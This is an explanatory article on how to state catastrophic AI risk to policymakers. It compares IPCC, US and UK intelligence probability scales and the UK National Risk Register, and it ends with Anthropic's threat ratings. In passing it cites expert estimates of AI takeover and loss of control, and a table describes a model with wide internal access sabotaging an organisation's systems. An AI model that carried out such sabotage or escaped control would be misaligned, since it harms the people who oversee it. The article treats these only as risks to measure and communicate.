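# Communicating Uncertainty about Catastrophic AI Risk to Decision-Makers

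## What a risk statement has to convey

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death or societal breakdown. Scientists, AI companies and government advisers describe that chance to decision-makers in several ways. Some use words such as "low" or "high". Some use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands in which each cell has a rating or colour. Others give a percentage, and a few refuse to give any number. Weather forecasters and doctors also communicate uncertain judgements, but they can usually look back at earlier storms or patients. Nobody can check a statement about an AI catastrophe against past cases, because none on this scale has happened.

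Suppose that a minister finds this invented line in a briefing note:

> There is a low risk of an AI-enabled catastrophe in the coming years.

Two advisers could sign that sentence, and the minister would have no way of noticing that one meant a 1-in-20 chance of a cyberattack that kills a few hundred people by 2028 and the other a 1-in-10,000 chance of human extinction by 2060.

### The parts of the statement

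To make a risk statement unambiguous, a writer has to specify the event, the period, the likelihood, the severity, the confidence behind the judgement, and the safeguards the estimate assumes.

The event is what would happen, as distinct from the harm that follows. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates the two. In its example of weapons misuse, the event is the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The word "catastrophe" in the briefing line does not distinguish between them.

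The period is the time within which the event would have to occur. Two warnings show how much the meaning of a percentage depends on the event and the period. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI foundation in September 2026, put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three, as Inc. Russia reports. By loss of control he means that AI systems determine the course of events and that people and institutions can no longer intervene effectively. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, put the probability of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Figures like Hinton's are informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes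 human extinction or a comparable disaster.

Christiano's and Hinton's percentages are similar but refer to different events, since people could lose control of AI and survive. The periods also differ by a factor of ten. A probability *p* over *n* years corresponds to a constant yearly probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). Christiano's 15% therefore comes to about 5.3% a year and Hinton's range to between 0.35% and 0.74%, which makes Christiano's yearly figure about seven to fifteen times as high. Christiano also seems to expect the danger to grow, since a steady 4% a year would add up to only 11.5% over three years.

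Likelihood is how probable the stated harm is within the stated period. A writer can express it as a word, a range or a single number, but none of these helps much if the other parts of the statement are missing. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives a number and an event but no period. The word "could" also makes the event unclear, because the number might be the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone or the chance that it does.

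Severity is how large the harm would be if it happened. The briefing line is easy to misread because many organisations use "risk" for a combination of likelihood and severity. On that usage, a small chance of an enormous harm may deserve a high rating. If the writer meant "low risk" as an overall rating, a reader who takes it to mean "improbable" has misunderstood it.

Confidence is the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement of likelihood or severity. An engineer who has watched thousands of valves fail and an adviser who has only an argument to go on may both estimate a likelihood of 10%, but a minister should probably treat the two figures differently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the AI developer Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating.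 This criticism is about confidence, so a critic can make it and still suspect that the rating is right.

The remaining part is the set of safeguards. Christiano told an audience in November 2026 that an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes, as La Nouvelle Tribune reports. That is a conditional probability, and a listener who drops the "if" has a different number. With invented figures, suppose that an analyst puts the chance of a given catastrophe at 2% if safeguards hold and 20% if they fail, and thinks it 70% likely that they hold. The analyst's overall probability is

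0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%.

A company might quote the 2% and a campaigner the 20%, and both would be quoting the analyst correctly.

A risk statement can also be ambiguous about whose safeguards and whose systems it covers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses risk with the company's existing protections in place. It also distinguishes between the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk posed by other developers' systems and the risk that would exist if the whole industry had similar models and practices. A developer could truthfully say that its own systems add little risk even if the total risk were large.

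A repaired version of the briefing line, again with an invented figure, might read:

> If developers keep their present safeguards, there is a 2% chance that an AI-assisted biological attack kills more than one million people before the end of 2031. Confidence in this estimate is low, because it rests on expert judgement and a few laboratory trials.

The new version is longer and gives critics more to attack, which is part of its value. Survey researchers must be about as explicit. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the MIT Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The question, which MIT FutureTech reproduces, specified a scenario without new safeguards, a level of harm, a source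 of risk and the years 2025 to 2030. It was weakest in defining the event, because the experts rated broad categories such as "dangerous capabilities", and two of them could reach the same level of harm by imagining quite different accidents.

### What counts as catastrophic

Severity is especially hard to convey because "catastrophic" has no settled meaning. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines the term; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archived copy of the act. The act applies to "frontier models", which it defines by the very large amount of computing power used to train them.

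| Source | Harm to people | Financial loss | Other harm | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in AGORA's copy | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | None | One incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
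| MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale intangible harm, for example to democratic norms | Any one of these harms is enough |
| February 2026 risk report, Anthropic | No figure | No figure | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | "Plain meaning", with no statutory threshold |
| Chin | Several million deaths | No figure | Severe disruption of the global social and political order | The figures are examples of "widespread and significant harm" |

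The Delphi threshold for deaths is 20,000 times the Californian one, and its financial threshold is 100 times as high. An accident that killed sixty people could be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall far short of mass death or societal breakdown. Even the Delphi definition combines harms of unequal severity, since a loss of $100 billion would be very serious but much less so than a million deaths. Anthropic's June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) recommends that lawmakers define the term in line with SB 53, although the company's own risk report uses the plain meaning.

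The probability of a catastrophe depends on the threshold used to define it. Saeri and colleagues note that one earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths, and they link this to the much lower estimates from such tournaments, 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. Without the thresholds, anyone comparing a tournament figure with a Delphi figure will attribute the whole gap to disagreement about AI, when part of it comes from different definitions of catastrophe.

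### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The form of a statement also limits the arithmetic a reader can do with it. An ordinal scale ranks things without fixing the distance between them. Ratings of "low", "medium" and "high" are ordinal, so high is worse than medium, but by an unknown amount. An interval scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. In degrees Celsius, for example, the gap from 10 to 20 equals the gap from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, so multiples make sense. Deaths, dollars and probabilities are measured on ratio scales, so a 20% chance is twice a 10% chance.

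Averaging ordinal severity ratings can hide large differences between risks. The Delphi study's severity scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). For physical harm, level 3 means 1 to 99 casualties, level 4 goes up to a million deaths, and level 5 lies above that. Experts spread 100 points across the levels, and Saeri and colleagues report a mean score for each risk. Suppose one risk is certain to land at level 3, while another has an even chance of landing at level 1 or level 5. Both have a mean severity of 3.0, though the first harms fewer than a hundred people and the second has an expected toll of at least half a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also publish the probability of each level, which readers need to tell such risks apart.

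### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Writers on risk use "calibrated" in two senses, and the difference is important for AI. Calibrated language uses words that a published table defines as probability ranges, such as "unlikely". A calibrated estimate is a probability from a source whose stated probabilities, over many forecasts, roughly match how often the events happen.

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 10% probability, about 10 of them should happen. The standard deviation of the count is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so 7 or 13 would not be surprising. A count of 30 would be strong evidence that events the forecaster rates at 10% happen closer to 30% of the time.

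A published table can define what a probability word means, but checking whether the estimates are accurate requires a record of outcomes. For example, an agency might define "unlikely" as a probability of 10 to 20%. Its analysts use the word for 100 judgements, all within that band, and every reader understands it as defined. If 40 of the events happen, the agency's estimates were badly wrong even though it communicated them clearly. A single forecast of 10% provides almost no evidence of accuracy, whether or not the event happens. Saeri and colleagues describe their own percentages as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

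### Why an AI catastrophe is hard to state

The most obvious obstacle is the lack of a base rate, a count of how often similar events have happened before. This is a bigger problem for some AI risks than for others. Cybercrime has a long history that can partly anchor an estimate. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement over risks without such a history, including dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The experts differed most over how much probability to put on the catastrophic end of the scale, which is the part a minister is asking about.

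The systems also change while people are assessing them. An estimate for this year's models may be a poor guide to next year's, which is partly why Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months. In August 2026, six months after the first report, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A risk statement about AI therefore needs to include the date it was made and probably an expiry date.

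Experts also disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe. Chin observes that writers on human extinction from AI mostly describe it vaguely, without the step-by-step path from present systems to the disaster that an engineer would ask for. He draws such paths for six risks, from weapons misuse to a gradual loss of control. This makes it easier to see which step a safeguard would block, but it does not give probabilities for the steps. Inc. Russia reports that some researchers are sceptical of scenarios in which AI soon destroys humanity, and regard cyberattacks, weapons development and mass disinformation as more immediate threats. Experts who disagree in this way may be estimating the probabilities of different events, and averaging their estimates can hide that.

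Safeguards are a further complication because a risk statement may itself prompt them. If a government hears of a 10% risk, tightens security and sees no disaster, nobody can easily tell whether the warning was mistaken or the response worked. Researchers can ask for estimates with and without safeguards, as the Delphi study did. But that study deliberately described "pragmatic" mitigation only briefly, and Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

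### Who decides, and what they need to know

Executives and boards of AI companies decide whether to release a model, restrict it or keep it for internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review their risk assessments when making that choice. A useful risk estimate tells them how much the release would change the risk, given the safeguards that would actually be running.

Legislators and regulators choose rules, so they need to compare the risk with and without a rule. Emergency planners need to know the kind and size of event, since hospitals and power grids call for different preparations, and they may want to prepare even for something improbable. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify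 (AGORA's copy of the act). Britain's AI minister has called for countries to build defences in response to warnings of an extinction-level event (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*).

Heads of government and finance ministers set spending, so it matters to them whether a risk is stated in numbers or words. A programme that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss from 2% to 1% saves an expected $1 billion a year, which they could not calculate from "low" and "very low". These leaders also weigh the danger against other aims. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the 27 leaders of the European Union held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, with Hinton among the invited speakers, and that the same meeting dealt with an investment need of at least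 €500 billion for "tech sovereignty". Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) describes a Union trying to protect society from AI's risks without falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Two days before the Dublin meeting, Hinton said publicly that he meant to tell government leaders about Christiano's warning that a takeover could come within eighteen months. The warning, as La Nouvelle Tribune quotes it, gives an event and a period but no likelihood.

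### Three positions

Advisers disagree about how to present catastrophic AI risk to decision-makers. Some favour a layered format, which combines a one-word overall rating with separate entries for likelihood, severity and confidence, so that busy readers can stop at the rating and sceptical ones can check the details. Advocates of numerical probabilities reply that people can agree on a word while meaning different things by it, and that others can compare even a rough percentage with other estimates, use it in calculations and perhaps one day score its accuracy. Opponents of both approaches argue that the evidence cannot support any single probability for an event without precedent. They would rather show decision-makers a range of scenarios and ask which policies work well across them.

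## The case for ratings with a separate confidence level

Supporters of layered formats point out that decision-makers have little time. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) introduces a public list of 95 risks, including pandemics, power cuts and cyberattacks. Officials score every risk on the same scales so that planners and businesses can compare them and decide what to prepare for first. Few ministers would read full analyses of all 95 risks, even though they would learn more from them.

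Bands also let experts give a joint estimate when they cannot agree on a number. Suppose three advisers put the chance of an attack at 6%, 10% and 18%. On the scale that American intelligence agencies use, all three figures fall in the "very unlikely" band, which runs from 5 to 20%. If the government would take the same precautions anywhere in that band, the advisers can report the band without settling on a number. This also avoids giving the minister an average of 11.3%, which would look far more exact than anything the advisers know. The drawback is that two advisers who say 4% and 6% nearly agree but land in different bands.

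The most important argument for AI is that a separate confidence level shows decision-makers when an estimate rests on weak evidence. A 10% estimate based on a few laboratory trials could change a great deal next year, and a minister who knows this might pay for more research or choose precautions that are easy to reverse. In a 2019 paper on American practice, the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence officers, wrote that confidence levels with explicit criteria should let analysts convey how certain they are about their data, sources, assumptions and methods, and help readers tell well-supported judgements from poorly supported ones. A separate confidence level also makes readers less likely to mistake a lack of knowledge for a low probability.

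Climate scientists and intelligence analysts separate likelihood from confidence but have no scale for severity. British emergency planners score severity, but the public guide to their method describes no confidence level. Anyone who wants a layered format for AI risk that covers all three therefore has to combine these designs.

### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave the panel's authors common rules for describing uncertainty, partly in response to an independent review of the panel's earlier practice.

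An author team first rates the evidence for a finding as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team then rates the degree of agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". Together the two ratings give nine possible combinations.

The team may then use the grid to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this, so two teams could assign different levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement, although more evidence and more agreement should go with higher confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against treating the level as a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other figure.

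Whether a team may take this step depends on where the finding falls in the grid. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, the team gives a confidence level or quantifies the uncertainty. If only one of these holds, it does so when possible and otherwise reports the two summary terms. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, it reports the summary terms alone. The rules are less specific about the middle of the grid, such as medium evidence with medium agreement.

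Likelihood comes last, and it is optional. The scale has seven terms:

- "virtually certain", 99 to 100%
- "very likely", 90 to 100%
- "likely", 66 to 100%
- "about as likely as not", 33 to 66%
- "unlikely", 0 to 33%
- "very unlikely", 0 to 10%
- "exceptionally unlikely", 0 to 1%

Most of these bands overlap. An event with a 0.5% chance is exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely all at once, so calling it "unlikely" is correct but not very helpful. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an exact range or a full probability distribution to any of these words when a team has enough information. They also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know, and the same rule would improve many conversations about AI.

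The note sets out six steps, based on how much a team knows, and the form of statement to use at each. At the lowest step, scientists understand the causes of a quantity poorly or cannot measure them, so the team gives the evidence and agreement terms without a confidence level. At the next two steps, the team knows the direction of a change but not its size, or knows the order of magnitude, and can assign confidence when possible. At the fourth, the team can give a range and may attach a likelihood to it. At the top two, the team can determine the probability of an event or the full distribution of a quantity. Confidence should already be "high" or "very high" at those steps, so the team need not mention it.

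A gradual loss of human control over AI probably belongs on the bottom step, because researchers disagree about the processes involved and nobody has observed the outcome. An AI-assisted cyberattack might reach the order-of-magnitude step, because there are records of past cybercrime. Under the IPCC's rules, a minister would receive the two risks in different forms and could see from the difference how much is known about each.

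Under the same rules, authors must still address poorly understood disasters. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage them to describe the tails of a distribution, meaning its improbable extremes, because an improbable outcome can matter greatly if it is very large, long-lasting or irreversible. They ask for numbers when possible and a qualitative description otherwise. Authors may also report findings in which they have low confidence, if the subject is of major concern and they explain why they are reporting it. But the extremes that a government most wants to hear about often have the thinnest evidence, and each team has to decide for itself whether they can be quantified.

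Some of the advice is about how a group reaches its judgement. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so members might write down their own assessments before discussing them. Experts also tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding a system. When one finding depends on another, the team should assess each separately. For an AI-assisted attack, the team would judge whether attackers obtain a weapon and, separately, how many people it would kill if they did. It might have high confidence in the second judgement and very little in the first.

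### Intelligence words, from Kent to the yardstick

Intelligence analysts had faced this problem by March 1951, when the CIA's Office of National Estimates called an attack by Soviet forces on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about 65%. When he asked members of the Board of National Estimates what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20 to 80%, according to an account quoted by Collins in *Words of estimative probability*.

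*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) opens with an officer describing aerial photographs. He reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is a fact. He adds that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, which is a judgement from the evidence. He then says that the country could easily lengthen the runways and that "it is possible" the country will do so, from which the listener learns very little. Kent argued for using a small set of phrases consistently, each with its own odds. His table, reproduced in Caplan's *Converting Ordinary Language to Probabilities*, puts five phrases between certainty and impossibility. One of them, "probable", means 75%, give or take about 12 points.

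Kent's scheme had no separate entry for confidence, and according to the CIA's introduction to a later copy of his essay, his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail". In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a two-part format much like modern ones, with a percentage for the probability of a judgement and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources. The agency discontinued the pilot, as the National Intelligence University recounts, though some later products still gave percentages or chances out of ten.

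The October 2002 US intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes attached confidence levels to its judgements without explaining what they meant, and the analysis turned out to be badly flawed. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence products properly expressed uncertainty or confidence. A 2007 directive told analysts to state their confidence but did not define the term. Sentences that mixed confidence with likelihood confused senior readers, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance on keeping the two apart.

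The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, made his rule general in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203. Analysts must choose a likelihood term from one of two parallel sets, which use different words, such as "unlikely" and "improbable", for the same seven bands. They may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. They must not state a confidence level in the same sentence as a likelihood.

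That ban is useful because a hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack". Under ICD 203, the analyst would write that an attack is unlikely, then say in a new sentence that the agency has high confidence in this judgement and explain why. ODNI also asks analysts to name the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, the signs that would change it. In an assessment of AI and biological weapons, one such sign might be a trial in which novices completed a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help.

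Britain's rules come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office responsible for standards of analysis across the country's intelligence agencies and departments. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a seven-band "probability yardstick" and a separate Analytical Confidence Rating, which it describes as covering "different but related aspects of uncertainty". PHIA used academic research to choose terms whose meanings match how an average reader would understand them. Analysts may use other words for probability, but PHIA expects them to state and explain what those words mean.

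| Kent, 1964 | ICD 203, United States | Probability yardstick, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| No term | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
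| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| No term | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |

The scales look alike, but a 40% chance is "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London, so a minister who reads reports from both countries could be misled. The British bands also have gaps between them, so an analyst whose estimate is 7% has to round it up or down. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, point out that an American analyst who writes "likely" is saying only that the estimate is between 55 and 80%. The analyst may have a narrower range in mind, such as 60 to 75%, which the word doesn't convey.

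British analysts define confidence as the soundness and stability of a judgement. Stability is useful to report for AI because a judgement about this year's models may not last. But the US National Intelligence University saw what appeared to be a default to "moderate" confidence in most intelligence products. If nearly every judgement has the same confidence level, reporting that level adds no information.

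### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the only one of these designs that scores severity. It is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's assessment of the most serious risks facing the country.

Each entry begins with a scenario. The officials responsible for a risk, called risk owners, describe a reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to a document on an earlier version of the method, held by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), having every owner describe a "challenging yet plausible" scenario keeps the government from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The 2026 edition adds a scenario in which a cyberattack disrupts water and wastewater services for a large population.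 Recovery could take several months and people could die, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the percentage chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious acts because malicious threats change faster. The five likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%.

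Because the same bands are used for two different periods, two risks can share a row of the matrix even though one is more than twice as likely in any given year. A likelihood score of 4 means a 5 to 25% chance within the period. Spread evenly over the period, that is 1.0 to 5.6% a year for a flood but 2.5 to 13.4% a year for a terrorist attack.

Officials assess impact by considering seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy and international order. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes scoring each kind from 0 to 5 by scope, scale and duration, then combining the scores into one. The scoring concentrates on harm within the UK even when the event happens abroad. This focus makes sense for a national emergency planner but undercounts the harm from a worldwide disaster.

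The two scores place the risk on a five-by-five matrix. A future pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A national power outage is also catastrophic but much less likely. The best argument for the design is that a minister can see both impact and likelihood at a glance.

The method deals with uncertainty through wide bands, worst-case scenarios and expert panels, which draw on industry, charities, academia and local bodies and are meant to prevent groupthink. But the UK government includes no confidence level in its public account of the method, so a score based on decades of flood records looks the same as one based on an argument. New Zealand Civil Defence's *Confidence Table*, which accompanies risk assessment guidance for local emergency groups, shows how planners could add one. It places supporting evidence in the "lowest" category if there are no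 historical events and no scientific model, and in the "highest" only if there is both a recent event of similar magnitude in the same community and a model of the best quality. An AI catastrophe would score at or near the bottom for evidence, perhaps for years. That rating would be accurate, but planners would learn little from seeing it repeated in every edition.

The UK government divides risks into acute ones, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which do their damage gradually over many years. It classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it in a companion document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Officials explain there that the lasting and systemic nature of chronic risks makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". They use scenarios, workshops and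 maps of how one risk affects another.

The AI chapter focuses on the most capable general models. The serious risks it lists include AI helping someone design a biological weapon or carry out more sophisticated cyberattacks, and countries entering an AI arms race. It does not score their likelihood or impact. An MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already covered them, but he did not say whether the national register would include them.

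AI does affect the matrix indirectly. Risk owners have to show how chronic risks make acute events worse, so the danger of AI-designed pathogens could raise the score for a biological attack. But the matrix shows only the resulting position, so a minister who wants to know how much of the risk comes from AI, and how much a rule on AI might remove, has to ask the officials who scored it.

### How the designs compare

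| Design | Likelihood levels | Lowest band | Period | What confidence measures | Who assigns the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC note, Mastrandrea and colleagues | 7, plus 3 occasional terms | 0–1% | Set in each finding | Evidence and agreement, on 5 levels | Teams of scientific authors |
| 1964 proposal, Kent | 5 between certainty and impossibility | 2–12% | Not fixed | No entry | Intelligence analysts |
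| ICD 203, ODNI | 7 | 1–5% | Set in each judgement | Logic, evidence and understanding of the topic | Intelligence analysts |
| Probability yardstick, PHIA | 7 | Above 0 to about 5% | Set in each judgement | Soundness and stability of the judgement | Intelligence analysts |
| National Risk Register, UK government | 5, with 5 impact levels | Below 0.2% | 2 years for malicious acts, 5 for other events | No entry in the public guide | Risk owners, with review by expert panels |

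All of these scales are coarsest at low probabilities, where catastrophic AI risk may well lie. The lowest bands of the IPCC scale, the British yardstick and the register have no useful lower limit, so each covers everything from its upper limit down to almost zero. Kent's scale and ICD 203 set a lower limit but have no term for anything below it. The next table places three probabilities on each scale, ignoring differences in time period.

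| Scale | 3% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Very unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Kent | Almost certainly not | No term | No term |
| ICD 203 | Almost no chance | No term | No term |
| UK yardstick | Remote chance | Remote chance | Remote chance |
| National Risk Register | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |

Differences between small probabilities matter when the harm is very large. For an event that would kill a million people, a 3% chance means 30,000 expected deaths and a 0.01% chance means 100. A British analyst would call both a "remote chance". The register distinguishes small probabilities best, but its lowest level still includes both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

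The obvious remedy is to add bands at the bottom, perhaps each a tenth of the one above. The government's scale already does this to some extent. This would help with AI only if experts can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 without past cases to count. If they cannot, finer bands would bring back the false precision that the bands were meant to avoid. Defenders of coarse scales can fairly say that a wide band accurately reflects what the experts know, but only when the band happens to match the experts' actual uncertainty. An expert's range of 0.1 to 10%, for example, does not fit into any single band of ICD 203, the yardstick or the register.

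### One attack, stated under each design

The invented estimate in the repaired briefing line is a 2% chance that, with present safeguards, an AI-assisted biological attack kills more than one million people before the end of 2031, roughly five years away. The evidence is expert judgement and a few laboratory trials. In this example, the experts also disagree widely, and 2% is the middle of their answers.

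Under the IPCC's rules, an author team would probably write:

> With present safeguards, an AI-assisted biological attack could kill more than one million people before the end of 2031 (limited evidence, low agreement).

The 2% no longer appears, because limited evidence and low agreement do not support a likelihood or even a confidence level. A minister learns that the danger is an unresolved scientific question but gets no help comparing it with other dangers. If the experts agreed closely, the authors could try to quantify the risk, and "very unlikely" would be the natural term.

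An American analyst has to commit to a likelihood:

> If present safeguards hold, there is almost no chance that an AI-assisted biological attack will kill more than one million people before the end of 2031. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on expert opinion and a few laboratory trials.

This is more useful for ranking, and the second sentence gives a sceptical reader something to question. But "almost no chance" is an alarming way to describe an estimate that implies at least 20,000 expected deaths. ICD 203 also permits "remote", which is less dismissive. A British analyst would write "remote chance" and attach an Analytical Confidence Rating.

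The register's entry would look quite different:

> Scenario: an attacker uses AI to develop and release a pathogen, killing more than one million people. Likelihood: 2 (0.2–1% within two years). Impact: 5 (catastrophic).

The register uses a two-year period because the attack is malicious. If the risk is constant, a 2% chance over five years becomes 1 − 0.98^(2/5), or about 0.8%, over two. The change of period alone moves the estimate from band 3 to band 2. The entry shows clearly how severe the attack would be, but not how weak the evidence is. An attack that kills a million people might not appear at all, since officials could decide it is one of the highly unlikely extremes that a reasonable worst case excludes, and score a smaller attack instead.

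A complete layered statement could use parts of each:

> Overall rating: high. Likelihood: remote chance (about 2% before the end of 2031, if present safeguards hold). Severity: more than one million deaths. Confidence: low, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree.

The overall rating is the weakest part of the statement, because the value of "high" depends on the rule that produced it, and readers need to be able to look that rule up. The statement also breaks an IPCC rule by giving a likelihood on such thin evidence. Anyone designing a layered format for AI has to choose between withholding a likelihood in such cases, as the IPCC does, and giving a judgement anyway, as intelligence agencies do. The agencies' approach seems better for a minister who must act in any case, provided that anyone who quotes the number also quotes the low confidence.

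### Standard terms for AI safety

Some AI safety researchers have discussed adopting a common vocabulary of this kind. One proposal is for the field to use standard terms for probability ranges, with the IPCC's terms as the default, especially in position papers, risk estimates and other public writing. The proposal draws on a comparison with climate change, where public debate also mixes real scientific disagreement with bad-faith opposition and a good deal of honest confusion. Specialists can already discuss numerical ranges, and people arguing in bad faith will not care about definitions, so standard terms might help only those who are honestly confused. One assumption behind the proposal is that most people who disagree, especially outside the field, are in that group.

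The case for the IPCC's version in particular is mostly practical. Climate scientists have used and refined a set of defined terms for about thirty years in a highly controversial field. Readers also benefit if the same word means the same thing in reports on climate and on AI. Supporters of the proposal accept that giving the actual numbers is often better, and they intend the defined terms for cases in which writers will use words anyway.

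One objection is that AI researchers sometimes need to express more extreme probabilities than the IPCC's scale allows. If "virtually certain" means 99 to 100%, there is no separate term for 99.99%. The gap at the low end is more serious for catastrophic risk, since "exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1-in-100 chance of disaster and a 1-in-a-million chance. Researchers could switch to numbers for such extremes, but they would then lose the common vocabulary for some of the most important estimates.

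Another objection concerns the choice of scale. The British yardstick's bands do not overlap, and UK officials already know it from government documents, but it is coarser at the extremes, which makes the previous problem worse. For a paper addressed to British ministers, familiarity may matter more than consistency with climate science. The choice is harder for a researcher who writes for several governments, because a 40% chance is "unlikely" on one official scale and a "realistic possibility" on another.

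A reviewer of the proposal suggested dropping the table of definitions and putting the probability in brackets after the word, as in "likely (75%)". Readers then have nothing to look up, and writers can choose whatever phrase suits the sentence. Experiments by Mandel and Irwin support this, finding that readers' interpretations matched the intended ranges much more closely when the numbers appeared beside the words. The number then conveys the estimate, and the word only makes the sentence easier to read.

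## How AI developers and governments now rate catastrophic risk

Anthropic already uses something close to a layered format in its risk reports. It describes what could go wrong, how large the harm might be, what its models can do and which safeguards it relies on. It then gives each threat a short overall rating, which is the part most people hear about. The Next Web notes that most press coverage of the second report, published on 14 August 2026, led on the misalignment rating, which had risen from "very low" to "low".

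### Four ratings in February 2026

In its first report, Anthropic rated four threats, using Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, as the main example.

| Threat | What could happen | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sabotage | An AI model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
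| Automated research and development (R&D) | AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power, or AI systems with dangerous goals cause catastrophic harm themselves | Very low |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain such weapons with AI's help | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Better-resourced groups make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

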